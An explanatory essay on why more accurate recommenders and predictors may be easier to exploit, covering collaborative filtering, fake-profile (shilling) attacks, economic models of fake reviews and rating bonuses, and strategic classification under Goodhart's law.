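# Why more accurate recommenders and predictors can be easier to exploit, and what to measure besides accuracy

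## What recommender accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A recommender predicts which items a person will like or choose and shows those first. Online shops use recommenders to fill a customer's front page, streaming services to order films and songs, and social networks to rank the posts in a feed. Most learn from records of what people have rated, bought or clicked. Since the field took shape in the 1990s, researchers have compared recommenders mainly by accuracy, which is how closely a system's predictions match ratings or choices that testers withheld from the system.

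People who make or sell items can gain from where a recommender ranks them. Manipulation means supplying data or content to change a system's output in one's own favour, whether or not doing so is illegal. The practice dates back to at least 2004, when Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* that on MovieLens, a film recommender at the University of Minnesota, advocates of particular genres or studios frequently gave a film high ratings right before its release to push others to see it.

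Higher accuracy could raise the return on manipulating a recommender. People follow a recommender that is usually right, which makes a place on its list worth paying for. The same reasoning would apply to any predictor whose output people act on. Judging this argument requires a precise definition of accuracy.

### How a recommender fills in a missing rating

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's tastes from the ratings or behaviour of similar people, or of similar items. The table below comes from *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, a set of textbook slides. Four users have rated five items from 1 to 5. Alice has rated only four of the items, and the system must predict her rating of the fifth, the target item.

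| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Target | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| User 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.54 |
| User 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.68 |
| User 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.72 |
| User 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.02 |

The last column is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite tastes) to +1 (the same pattern of likes and dislikes). The calculation starts by subtracting each person's average from their ratings of the four shared items. Alice's average is 3.25, so her ratings become +1.75, −0.25, +0.75 and −2.25. User 2's become +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Multiplying the two rows item by item and adding the products gives 1.75. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(8.75 × 0.75) ≈ 2.56, gives 0.68, which is much higher than anyone else's correlation in the table.

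The simplest method copies the rating of the most similar user, so the system predicts that Alice will give the target a 2. Working systems consult more people. Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan (2011), in *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, suggest 20 to 50 neighbours as a starting point in many domains, and the usual formula also corrects for the fact that some people rate everything high:

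prediction = Alice's average + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] ÷ Σ |similarity|

With User 2 as the only neighbour, this gives 3.25 + (2 − 3) = 2.25.

An alternative to this user-based filtering is item-based filtering, which compares columns instead of rows. Two items count as similar if the same people tend to like both, and the system predicts Alice's rating of the target from her own ratings of the items most like it. By cosine similarity, a common measure, the target is closest to Item 4 (0.98) and Item 1 (0.90). Alice gave those a 1 and a 5, so the predicted rating is their weighted average, 2.91. Large shops came to prefer this method because similarities between items change slowly when each item has many ratings, so a shop can compute them in advance.

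### How testers score the predictions

Nobody knows what Alice would really think of the target, so testers hide ratings they do have and check whether the system can recover them. The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss:

mean absolute error = Σ |true rating − predicted rating| ÷ number of hidden ratings

To test the copy-the-nearest-user method, we can hide the target ratings one at a time. User 1's nearest neighbour is User 3, so the system predicts 4 where the truth is 5. For User 3 it predicts 5 where the truth is 4. User 2 only faintly resembles User 1, and copying User 1 gives 5 where the truth is 2. User 4 correlates negatively with everyone, so the method has no sensible prediction to make. The average error over the three ratings it can predict is (1 + 1 + 3) ÷ 3 = 1.67. Real systems do much better. Herlocker and colleagues noticed that many new algorithms for film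 ratings had an error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale, and that older ones did about as well after careful tuning. People are not consistent when they rate the same film twice, which may limit how low the error can go. Herlocker and colleagues wondered whether any user would notice a change of 0.01.

A shop that shows ten books needs to get those ten right, and errors far down the ranking don't matter. *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005) criticizes the mean absolute error because it counts a miss on a book the reader will never see as heavily as a miss on the top recommendation. Recall in the top k items avoids this problem. Suppose a reader has rated 32 books, the tester hides 8 of them, and the system then recommends k = 10 books. If 2 of the 8 hidden books are on the list, recall is 25 percent. Precision, the share of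 the list that consists of hidden books, is 20 percent.

Both measures count a recommendation as a success only if the reader had already found that book, so a good book the reader has never come across scores the same as a bad one.

### Adding a few fake profiles

In a fake-profile attack, also called shilling or profile injection, someone creates accounts whose ratings or clicks promote or demote a chosen item. The textbook slides add one such account to Alice's table. The account rates the first four items 5, 3, 4 and 3, which nearly matches Alice's ratings, and gives the target a 5. Its correlation with Alice is 0.87, higher than User 2's 0.68, so the method that copies the nearest user now predicts 5 instead of 2.

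The prediction moves much further under some methods than others. The next table shows Alice's predicted rating under four methods, with one or three copies of the fake profile.

| Method | No fake profiles | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the most similar user | 2.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Average the positively correlated users, weighted by similarity | 2.00 | 3.68 | 4.38 |
| Average Alice's ratings of the two most similar items, weighted by similarity | 2.91 | 2.98 | 3.02 |
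| Average everybody's ratings of the target | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.86 |

Copying one neighbour is the extreme case, because a single account that resembles Alice determines the whole prediction. A weighted average still gives User 2 some influence. The item-based prediction hardly changes, since it combines Alice's own two ratings and the fake accounts can change only their weights. In the last row, each fake profile is one of only a few raters. In a shop where thousands have rated the item, it would have almost no effect on that row's result, but a prediction from Alice's nearest neighbours would still depend on only a few accounts.

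The fake profile in this example copies three of Alice's four ratings exactly, but outsiders can seldom see an individual's ratings. Researchers have used simulations on real rating data to measure how well attacks work when the attacker knows less.

### Accurate lists and useful lists

The best-known complaint about accuracy concerns usefulness to users, not attackers. In *Being accurate is not enough* (2006), McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued that the field's narrow focus on accuracy had been misguided and even detrimental, and that the recommendations that score best on the standard metrics are sometimes not the most useful ones. They offered informal arguments rather than an experiment, and they criticized both the metrics and the way researchers run tests.

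*Human-centered recommender systems* (Konstan and Terveen, 2021) recounts a favourite illustration of Riedl's. He said he could build a supermarket recommender with a very high purchase rate from a printed sign telling shoppers to buy bananas and bread. Most American shoppers buy both, so the sign would nearly always be right, but it would be nearly useless because they had already decided what to do about both items.

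Tests on hidden ratings have the same bias. All the hidden items are ones the user has already found, so the tests favour systems that stay close to what the user knows. Konstan and Terveen describe the results as conservative and boring. About a month after their own site, MovieLens, switched to item-based filtering, users began to complain that the recommendations were not bold enough. Konstan and Terveen give the Netflix Prize as a larger example. The competition, announced in 2006, offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in predicting withheld film ratings. It drew many talented people into the field but, in their view, had them work on a problem largely irrelevant to users. Netflix never replaced its own algorithms with the winning one.

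As a remedy, McNee, Riedl and Konstan proposed evaluating recommenders from the user's side. In *Meeting User Information Needs in Recommender Systems*, a dissertation from the same year, McNee (2006) adds that people come to a recommender to find new information, and what they are looking for changes from one visit to the next, so the list should fit the current task as well as the person.

Some experimental evidence already supported this. Ziegler and colleagues used 361,349 ratings by 10,339 members of BookCrossing, a book-exchange site. For each reader, they had a standard algorithm rank 50 candidate books, then cut the list to 10, balancing predicted liking against variety. The top book kept its place. For each later position, they ranked the remaining candidates once by predicted liking and once by how little their topics overlapped with those of the books already chosen, then picked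 the book with the best weighted combination of the two ranks. The weight on variety ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

In offline tests, lists with no added variety had a precision of 3.64 percent for item-based and 3.69 percent for user-based filtering, and a recall of 7.32 and 5.76 percent. All four figures fell as the weight on variety rose, most steeply between 20 and 40 percent. The team then ran a three-week survey in which 2,125 BookCrossing members each rated the individual books on one list and then the list as a whole. There were twelve kinds of list (two algorithms at six levels of variety), so about 177 people saw each kind. Ratings of individual books generally went down as variety went up, in line with the offline scores. But satisfaction with the whole list rose for item-based filtering, peaking at a weight of 40 percent, where on average no more than three of the ten books differed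 from the original list. At 90 percent, satisfaction was lower than with no added variety.

This is good evidence that a list can improve while its items get individually worse, though it is weaker than its reputation suggests. The rise and fall in satisfaction was significant only at the 10 percent level, and user-based filtering showed no measurable effect. In a regression across all respondents, both the ratings of the books and the perceived range of the list predicted overall satisfaction. But each respondent gave all of those scores in one sitting, so a generous mood would raise them all.

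Researchers acknowledged the limits of offline accuracy tests but continued to rely on offline experiments. Introducing a workshop in 2012, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues wrote that error on held-out ratings was by far the dominant offline test, and that researchers generally agreed it was far from enough. In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, Jannach and Bauer (2020) found 117 papers on recommenders at two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, over 92 percent of which relied exclusively on offline experiments. At the field's specialist conference, the share was almost three in four.

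*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) is the most direct assessment of whether practice has changed since then. It argues that researchers still tune their systems to historical data, although ranking measures such as precision and recall have displaced rating error. It cites a review of evaluation research from 2017 to 2022 in which 32 percent of papers used a single metric and over 70 percent used three or fewer. It also reports that some reviewers have objected to user studies for showing no improvement in an algorithm. The paper is a polemic, though it credits newer platforms that let academics test on live readers, and its counts are hard to dispute. Work on travel recommenders also prioritises accuracy, which, according to *Point of Interest Recommendation* (2025), favours popular, easily predicted places that travellers could probably find unaided.

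Jannach and Bauer point out that companies reporting on deployed systems judge success by business indicators specific to the application. Their reports seldom include enough detail for outsiders to tell how offline accuracy related to the result.

### From usefulness to manipulation

That dispute concerns only honest users. McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued that an accurate list can serve people badly, but their argument does not directly support the further claim that an accurate list is also more profitable to manipulate. Two years earlier, Riedl and Konstan, with Herlocker and Terveen, had explicitly left robustness to manipulation out of their survey of evaluation methods. They considered it important but thought the field needed to do much more work before it could agree on how to measure it.

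The further claim runs together two links that can hold or fail separately. One goes from accuracy to the follow rate, the share of people shown a recommendation who act on it. The other goes from accuracy to sensitivity, which is how much the output changes for a given change in the input data. Both feed into the attack profit, the manipulator's gain from extra exposure minus the cost of producing it. For someone selling a product, that comes to roughly:

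attack profit = users × exposure gain × follow rate × profit per sale − cost of the attack

The exposure gain is the rise, caused by manipulation, in the share of users who are shown the target item. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors and some fake accounts raise the share who see a certain book by 2 percentage points. Another 2,000 people see it, and at a follow rate of 5 percent the seller gains 100 sales. If people trust a more accurate recommender enough to double the follow rate, the same accounts bring in 200 sales. If that recommender also halves the exposure gain, the number falls back to 100. Judging whether a more accurate recommender is easier to exploit therefore requires evidence about both how much people trust it and how far fake data moves its output.

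People who ran early recommenders reported impressions that bear on the follow rate, though they did not count how many users followed which recommendations. Herlocker and colleagues found that users do not automatically trust a recommender, and that many tested MovieLens by looking up films they already loved or hated. A recommender that suggests only unfamiliar items may fail this test because it leaves out films the user is sure to enjoy. Konstan and Terveen see a use even for obvious recommendations like the bananas, which may persuade a new user that the system understands them. The easy hits that inflate an accuracy score may therefore also build the trust that a manipulator would want to exploit.

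There are examples both for and against a link between accuracy and sensitivity to fake profiles. *Is Trust Robust?* (O'Donovan and Smyth, 2006) studied a method that gives more weight to users whose past predictions have turned out well. Researchers had introduced the method to improve accuracy, but fake profiles shifted its predictions for the target item more than they shifted an ordinary collaborative filter's. The fake accounts agreed with one another, so they raised each other's trust scores when the system calculated them. *Model-Based Collaborative Filtering as a Defense Against Profile Injection Attacks* (Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig, 2006) proposed protecting against fake profiles with methods that first condense the ratings into a model. One of these methods, which describes users by a small number of hidden taste groups, kept comparable accuracy.

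Some changes made for accuracy should also make attacks harder. Pearson correlation overstates the similarity of users who have only a few rated items in common. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a correction that multiplies the similarity by n/50 when two users share n items and n is below 50, which improved predictions in experiments. Under that rule, a fake account that shares five items with Alice keeps a tenth of its similarity. It would have to rate many more items to outrank an honest neighbour with a long history.

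The word "accuracy" is also ambiguous in another way. Historical accuracy is how well predictions match held-out data collected before anyone responded to the system. Accuracy after response is how well predictions match the truth once people have changed their behaviour because of the system. Testers usually want to measure historical accuracy, but they take their data from the log of a running service, after some people have already responded to it.

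Repeating the earlier test on Alice's table with the three fake profiles left in halves the mean absolute error, from 1.67 to 0.83, even though the prediction for Alice has gone from 2 to 5. The system predicts the fake accounts' target ratings perfectly because each account's nearest neighbour is another fake account with the same target rating. The errors for Users 1, 2 and 3 are still 1, 3 and 1, so the mean over six ratings is 5 ÷ 6.

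Honest users can also distort the ratings data. Konstan and Terveen recount a 2003 experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which recommendations changed what people thought of the recommended items. A wrong or manipulated prediction can therefore bias later ratings instead of being corrected by them. If Alice sees a predicted 5 and rates the item a 4 when she would otherwise have given it a 3, the system logs her 4 as an honest opinion and uses it to make predictions for similar users.

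## Economic models: how trust in ratings changes the payoff to manipulation

Suppose a shop has 100,000 users and a seller earns $10 on each sale of a product. For $1,500, the seller can buy enough fake profiles to get the product shown to 5,000 more users, or 5% of the total. The table shows the profit from this attack under the shop's current recommender and under two more accurate replacements.

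| Recommender | Exposure gain | Follow rate | Extra sales | Gain before cost | Attack profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5 points | 2% | 100 | $1,000 | −$500 |
| More trusted | 5 points | 4% | 200 | $2,000 | +$500 |
| More trusted and harder to move | 2 points | 4% | 80 | $800 | −$700 |

With the other quantities fixed, attack profit rises only if the follow rate grows proportionally more than the exposure gain shrinks:

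(new follow rate ÷ old follow rate) × (new exposure gain ÷ old exposure gain) > 1

The second replacement fails this test, since 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the exposure gain had fallen only to 3 points, the product would be 1.2, and the seller would do better than under the present recommender but still lose $300. At a 4 percent follow rate, the attack makes money only if the exposure gain is above 3.75 points.

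*Attacking Recommender Systems* (Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre, 2007) includes an early cost-benefit analysis of rating manipulation, which found that outside attackers could profit even after paying for the ratings they inserted.

Buyers who suspect manipulation may trust what they see less, and sellers can choose how much to fake. The formula leaves out both reactions, but economists have modelled them, mostly for star ratings and written reviews rather than personalised recommendations. In their models, how strongly demand responds to a rating corresponds to the follow rate.

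### How accuracy changes the incentive to fake

Yasui and Yoshimoto (2025), in *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews*, model competing firms whose ratings are the sum of true quality, a boost from fake reviews, and noise from the varied tastes of honest reviewers. A buyer who has never heard of fake reviews estimates quality like this:

estimated quality = average quality + λ × (rating − average quality)

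λ = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and noise have equal variance, λ is 0.5, and a fake boost of one point raises the buyer's estimate by half a point. Halving the standard deviation of the noise raises λ to 0.8, so the same boost adds 0.8 of a point. Buyers who allow for fakes use a smaller λ, but it also rises as honest ratings become more accurate. Yasui and Yoshimoto prove that sellers facing such buyers then fake more on average, if quality varies more than the noise does.

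Sellers can fake more ratings without earning more profit. When buyers correctly anticipate how much sellers fake, they subtract the expected boost from the ratings, so average prices and sales are the same as if nobody faked, but sellers have still paid for the fakes. In Yasui and Yoshimoto's numerical examples, profits fall as honest ratings become more accurate, because sellers spend more on faking and gain almost no extra revenue. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) had earlier called this a "rat race". When honest opinions are precise enough, firms of every quality would be better off if manipulation were impossible. But a firm that stopped on its own would do worse, because buyers would keep discounting its rating.

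Naive buyers do not discount ratings for possible fakes, so they overestimate the products and buy too much. In the same numerical examples, they are worse off than they would be without fakes. Sellers also fake more when they face naive buyers.

These results depend on how fake reviews affect the rating. Yasui and Yoshimoto assume that a given amount of manipulation effort boosts a rating equally whether honest ratings are noisy or precise, so greater accuracy increases trust in the rating without making it less sensitive to fakes. This assumption is reasonable when a platform improves accuracy by dropping inexperienced reviewers, but less so when accuracy comes from having many more reviews, because each fake then makes up a smaller share of the total.

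*Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) models firms that anonymously promote their own products online. It opens with a 1999 campaign in which a marketing firm's employees, writing in the style of fans, recommended Christina Aguilera on Britney Spears message boards. In the model, two firms sell rival products at the same price. Informed customers post a fixed number of honest messages praising the better product, and both firms can add anonymous messages praising their own. An uninformed buyer reads one message at random and cannot tell who wrote it.

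Suppose 20 honest messages all praise the better of two products, and a buyer reads one message at random. If the firm with the worse product posts 5 messages of its own, the chance that the buyer reads praise for that product rises from zero to 5 in 25, or 20 percent. If the firm with the better product then also posts 5, its chance rises only from 80 to 83 percent, because honest customers already supply most of its praise. The firm with the worse product has more to gain, and in equilibrium it posts more. Messages remain persuasive because the better product still gets most of the praise in total, so a buyer does well to follow the message they read.

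With N honest messages, the first fake message for the worse product adds roughly a 1-in-N chance of a sale. If that chance times the price is less than the cost of the message, neither firm posts anything. At a price of $10 and a cost of 10 cents, firms stop posting once there are more than 100 honest messages. More honest data therefore reduces the payoff to manipulation in Mayzlin's model, whereas more precise honest data increases the incentive to manipulate in Yasui and Yoshimoto's. A designer could not tell from an accuracy score which of the two had happened.

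### When fake reviews carry information

Fake reviews can make ratings more informative. Suppose two products have true ratings of 3 and 4. If fake reviews add 0.5 to the better product's rating and 0.1 to the other's, the gap widens from 1 to 1.4, and buyers can tell the products apart more easily from noisy ratings. If the amounts are swapped, the gap narrows to 0.6. Dellarocas proves more generally that manipulation makes a forum more informative if better firms do more of it, and less informative if worse firms do.

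Whether good or bad firms manipulate more depends on which gain more, after costs, from extra manipulation. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) write in *Misinformation and Mistrust* that Dellarocas's favourable case, in which good firms manipulate more, arises when demand rises ever more steeply with ratings. They find this plausible, given how much ratings influence search results. Yasui and Yoshimoto's firms are also in the favourable case. A better reputation lets a firm sell more units at a higher price, so profit grows roughly with the square of reputation, and raising reputation from 3 to 4 is worth more than raising it from 2 to 3. Mayzlin's firms are in the unfavourable case because honest praise substitutes for paid praise.

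*Controlling Fake Reviews* (Yasui, 2023) also reaches the favourable case, but through a different mechanism, and adds a platform that sets the rules. A seller recruits people to buy the product and leave a good review, then refunds them, while the platform keeps its fee. On a $20 product with a 15 percent fee, the seller receives $17 from the platform and refunds $20, so the review costs $3. At a price of $40, it would cost $6. Sellers with a good reputation charge more and therefore pay more for each fake, so sellers with a low reputation fake the most. Among sellers with the same reputation, though, those with better products fake more. They expect honest reviews to raise their price later, which will make fakes more expensive, and boosting their reputation now lets them buy fewer fakes then.

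The platform in this model controls how strictly it filters suspicious reviews and how quickly old reviews lose weight. Both rules change the incentive to fake:

- Looser filtering brings more fakes, because more of them survive to affect the rating. Noisier honest reviews bring fewer, which agrees with Yasui's later result with Yoshimoto.
- Sellers fake most after their rating drops, so bad ratings recover faster than the platform intended, as if new reviews carried extra weight. To compensate, the platform should give new reviews less weight than it would if nobody faked.

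Strict filtering generally reduces the bias of credulous buyers, but it can also make ratings less informative for rational ones. When good sellers fake more than bad sellers, the faking itself is a sign of quality, and filtering removes it. This is a weak reason to loosen a filter, because it applies only where good sellers do more of the faking, and a platform cannot check that unless it can measure quality independently.

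### Bonuses for a perfect score

In the models so far, a higher rating benefits the seller only because buyers think better of the product. Platforms also award badges and prominent placement to sellers whose score is high enough. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) studies the effects of these rewards when buyers fully understand that sellers fake ratings.

Each seller has high or low quality and an honest rating, the score it would show without manipulation. The higher the honest rating, the likelier it is that quality is high. The seller then chooses a displayed score, at or above the honest one, to maximise:

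payoff = bonus for the score + demand from buyers who believe it − cost of reaching it

Because platforms round averages, a seller with an honest average of 4.9 can display 5.0 by adding one fake five-star review for every honest review. A seller with an honest average of 4.4 needs eleven fakes for every honest review. Fake reviews also cost some sellers more than others. Buyers see only the displayed score, but they know what share of the sellers showing each score are high quality, which Nguyen calls the score's credibility.

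Without a bonus, a higher score is always more credible than the one below it. If 5.0 were no more credible than 4.9, no seller would pay extra to reach it. Only sellers with an honest 5.0 would then have that score, which would make it more credible than 4.9. Buyers' scepticism lowers the value of every inflated score but doesn't change their order.

A bonus given only for a score of 5.0 can reverse that order. Nguyen's numerical example has seven scores, from 4.4 to 5.0, and assumes that half of sellers have high quality. Units are scaled so that moving a seller's buyers from certainty of low quality to certainty of high quality is worth 1. The last column gives a buyer's expected gain from seeing the ratings, on a scale where a high-quality purchase is worth 1.

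| Bonus for 5.0 | Sellers showing 5.0 | High quality among those at 5.0 | High quality among those at 4.9 | Value of ratings to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 0.0285 |
| 2 | 50.2% | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.0242 |
| 16 | 93.2% | 52.5% | 81.1% | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 99.998% | 50.0% | 81.1% | 0.0000015 |

When the bonus is 2, a seller with an honest rating of 4.9 who inflates it to 5.0 gains the bonus but loses about 0.15 in demand, because buyers trust a 5.0 less. The net gain is 1.85. Under Nguyen's assumed distribution of costs, this gain exceeds the cost of inflating the rating for 84 percent of these sellers.

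Sellers cluster at the top score because the platform pays the bonus for the score itself, regardless of whether buyers trust it. In this example, distrust can lower a seller's payoff by at most 1 unit, while the bonus has no limit. As the bonus grows, it covers the cost of reaching the top score for nearly every seller, including those who start at 4.4. A few sellers with very high costs never raise their scores.

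When the bonus is large, a score of 4.9 becomes trustworthy but rare. No seller fakes a 4.9 any more, so those who still have one are honest, and 81 percent of them have high quality. At a bonus of 100, a buyer would almost never come across a seller with that score.

Rational buyers cannot undo the damage from manipulation. With a bonus of 16, they correctly conclude that a seller showing 5.0 has a 52.5 percent chance of high quality. But that group mixes sellers with an honest score of 4.4, 7 percent of whom have high quality, and sellers with an honest score of 4.9, 81 percent of whom do. A buyer who wants at least a 60 percent chance would have bought only from the second group, but now that both groups show the same score, the buyer buys from neither.

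Nguyen proves that this loss affects every kind of decision a buyer might make. The proof shows that a larger bonus has the same effect as overwriting labels at random, which cannot help any buyer. Suppose 70 percent of the sellers at some lower score used to stay there, and after the bonus increases only 40 percent do. Randomly keeping four-sevenths of the old labels at that score and changing the rest to 5.0, without looking at anyone's quality, produces exactly the new pattern. Economists call the new ratings a garbling of the old ones, in Blackwell's sense. The theorem covers only bonuses above a threshold, about 14.8 in the example. Below that, the only evidence for the decline is the computed cases in the table.

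The proof assumes that among sellers with the same honest rating, good and bad ones face the same costs and rewards for faking. Equal shares of each then move up, so moving up is not evidence of quality. If faking cost good sellers less, moving up would be evidence of quality, as in Dellarocas's favourable case, and the theorem would no longer apply. The assumption could also fail the other way, with bad sellers facing lower costs or higher rewards. Nguyen cites a study of purchased Amazon reviews, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, in which fake reviews raised sales and mostly promoted low-quality products. This doesn't establish that the assumption fails, since low-quality sellers also start from lower honest ratings and so have more reason to fake.

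Buyers in Nguyen's model also see only the score. On most real platforms, buyers can see how many reviews a product has and when they were posted, which may help them distinguish some of the sellers at 5.0. The model keeps quality and prices fixed, so it leaves out any improvement in service that the bonus might encourage.

Nguyen does not model the accuracy of a recommender, but the results are relevant to it. If a recommender gives extra places to top-rated products, each place is worth more when more people follow the list, so a rise in the follow rate would work like a larger bonus. Nguyen's closest test of trust keeps the bonus at 2 and makes demand from informed buyers 2.2 times as important to sellers. More sellers with lower honest ratings manipulate their ratings up to 4.9, because buyers trust that rating. The share of high-quality sellers at 4.9 falls from 80 to 64 percent, and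 the value of the ratings to buyers drops from 0.0242 to 0.0200. This is one computed case, not a general result.

### Does warning buyers help?

Knapp's *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (2026) models the effect of a campaign that makes some naive buyers aware of fake reviews. Each buyer reads one review, which rates a product's quality from 0 to 1. Real reviewers report the true quality, while fake reviewers don't know it and only want to make a sale. Naive buyers believe the rating. Aware buyers allow for the chance that the review is fake, in which case it gives no information about the product and their best estimate is the average quality.

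In Knapp's model, fake reviewers spread their reviews over a range from some threshold c up to 1, a perfect review. If they always wrote perfect reviews, aware buyers would learn to ignore such reviews. Higher reviews in this range persuade naive buyers more and aware buyers less. These effects cancel exactly, so every fake review has the same chance, c, of making a sale. The model therefore predicts that some fakes will be moderate and may even mention small flaws.

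Solving Knapp's equation for c shows how much warnings reduce the payoff. The figures below assume that half of all reviews are fake and that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer who sees no review would buy 50 percent of the time.

| Share of buyers who are naive | Chance that a fake review makes a sale |
|---|---|
| 75% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 25% | 66.0% |
| Close to 0% | 58.6% |

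Warning buyers about fake reviews lowers the payoff to posting them, but even when nearly all buyers are aware that some reviews are fake, a product with a fake review still sells more than it would with no review. Aware buyers cannot ignore every favourable review, because many are real.

The buyers who stay naive benefit from a campaign, since the fakes they believe become less extreme. Those who were already aware lose, because fakes spread to ratings they used to be able to trust. When the naive share falls from 75 to 25 percent, the lowest fake review drops from 0.875 to 0.66. Knapp proves that a campaign helps buyers as a whole when almost all of them are naive or almost all are aware, and numerical checks suggest that it generally helps in between.

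In an earlier model by Kartik and colleagues (2007), the opposite happens to naive buyers. As their share shrinks, the sender exaggerates more, and the remaining naive buyers are hurt more. The sender is always biased, and aware buyers know by exactly how much, so they can subtract the bias. In Knapp's model, aware buyers never know whether a particular review is fake, so a fake reviewer has a reason to imitate genuine reviewers. Knapp's assumption seems closer to how anonymous reviews work.

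Warnings can also work through the people who write honest reviews. Knapp considers reviewers who want to help buyers and know that buyers distrust high praise. They understate the quality of excellent products so that aware buyers will believe them. If all real reviewers do this and quality is evenly spread, no real review exceeds a certain level. Fake reviews can't exceed it either, and the result is the same as if every buyer were aware. This works only if naive buyers make up no more than about 17 percent of all buyers when half the reviews are fake, or about 52 percent when a tenth are.

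Knapp's equation can also be used to test whether a cleaner system is more worth attacking. Suppose nearly every buyer is aware, half of all reviews are fake, and the platform introduces a filter that removes eight out of nine fakes. One review in ten is now fake, and buyers trust reviews more. A fake that gets through now leads to a sale 76 percent of the time, up from 58.6 percent. Since 50 percent would buy without a review, the fake's effect has tripled, from 8.6 percentage points to 26. But only one fake in nine gets through, so if blocked fakes have no effect, the average attempt achieves a third of what it did before. This agrees with the condition at the start of this section, because trust rose by a factor of 3 while exposure fell by a factor of 9, which made manipulation less profitable.

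### When scepticism limits the payoff

Scepticism works best when buyers know roughly how common fake reviews are and the reviews benefit sellers only by changing what buyers believe. Gandhi and colleagues checked the first condition with survey experiments that paid Amazon shoppers for accurate answers. The shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews are overall, but were poor at spotting which products used them. Their scepticism is therefore poorly targeted and hurts honest sellers too.

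Gandhi and colleagues then simulated the Amazon marketplace, using data that included about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought fake reviews. They separated misinformation, the effect of false ratings on what people buy, from mistrust, the effect of knowing that some ratings are false. Together they cost buyers about $0.24, or 1 percent of the median purchase price. Misinformation alone would have cost buyers much more, but mistrust alone left them slightly better off because sellers who could not rely on their ratings had to compete on price.

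The simulation also suggests that platforms have little reason to encourage scepticism. Amazon's revenue rose with both buyers' trust and misinformation, so removing every fake, along with the mistrust fakes cause, would have slightly reduced its revenue. The platform did best when trust rose but the number of fakes did not fall much. This is also the worst case in the attack-profit formula, because the follow rate rises while the exposure gain stays the same.

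Buyers' scepticism does much less to deter manipulation when the reward comes from the score itself. A seller at the top of the page gets extra views even if buyers distrust its product, and enough of those views can outweigh a lower chance of a sale on each one. Nguyen proposes dividing a fixed amount of exposure among sellers according to credibility instead of the displayed score. One version gives each seller a weight of 1 plus the probability that its quality is high. With the credibilities from the table at a bonus of 2, a seller at 4.9 would get a weight of 1.80 and one at 5.0 a weight of 1.65, though sellers would then change what they fake and the credibilities would shift. Nguyen proves that once sellers have adjusted, higher scores are always more credible again. The proof does not show that this rule is the best or that it makes ratings more informative overall. To use it, a platform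 would need evidence of quality that sellers cannot buy, such as independent audits or complaint records.

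## Mathematical models: how predictors lose accuracy when people respond to them

Economic models of ratings describe what sellers gain from manipulation and what buyers lose. Computer scientists and economists have also modelled the problem from the designer's side, asking how accurate a predictor remains after people adapt to it.

The general idea dates from at least 1975, when the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in his work on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Simple models give exact answers to two questions the law leaves open: how much accuracy a predictor will lose, and whether a designer who expects the loss can reduce it.

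### The strategic classification game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, which is a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant, who represents everyone subject to the rule, sees it and can then alter those features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so people alter their features only if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants to give each person the decision that was correct for their original features.

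Hardt and colleagues open with studies showing that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books to decide whom to admit, but parents could then fill an attic with books nobody reads. As an invented example, suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books do well at the school and other children do not. Books cost $5 each, and every family will spend up to $200 to get a place.

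If the school admits everyone with at least 100 books, families with 60 to 99 will buy enough to qualify. The rule made no mistakes on the old records, but it now wrongly admits all of their children. A school that expects this can require 140 books instead. The families that can afford to reach 140 are exactly those that started with at least 100, so the decisions are all correct again. However, the 100-book rule would still score better on the old records, because a 140-book rule wrongly rejects every child there with 100 to 139 books.

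In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) define measures that correspond to historical accuracy and accuracy after response. In their example, a social network ranks pages. The number of likes may help predict which pages are good, but it is easy to inflate, so a rule that stays accurate after people respond will give likes little weight.

Because of the higher bar, a family with 110 books, whose child deserved a place all along, must now spend $150 on 30 more. Milli and colleagues call the average of this cost among qualified people the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution cannot improve its accuracy after people respond without increasing this burden. The burden can also be larger for disadvantaged groups, and the gap between groups then widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

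Finding the best rule can take more than raising a threshold. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. With general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result for strategic classification, which it treats as a special case of predictions that change the data they are about.

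Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what spammers would lose by altering each attribute of a message. Removing a link to malware, for instance, would defeat the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when they assumed only a little gaming and their estimates of these losses were substantially wrong. However, they simulated the gaming with their model rather than observing spammers who had seen the classifier.

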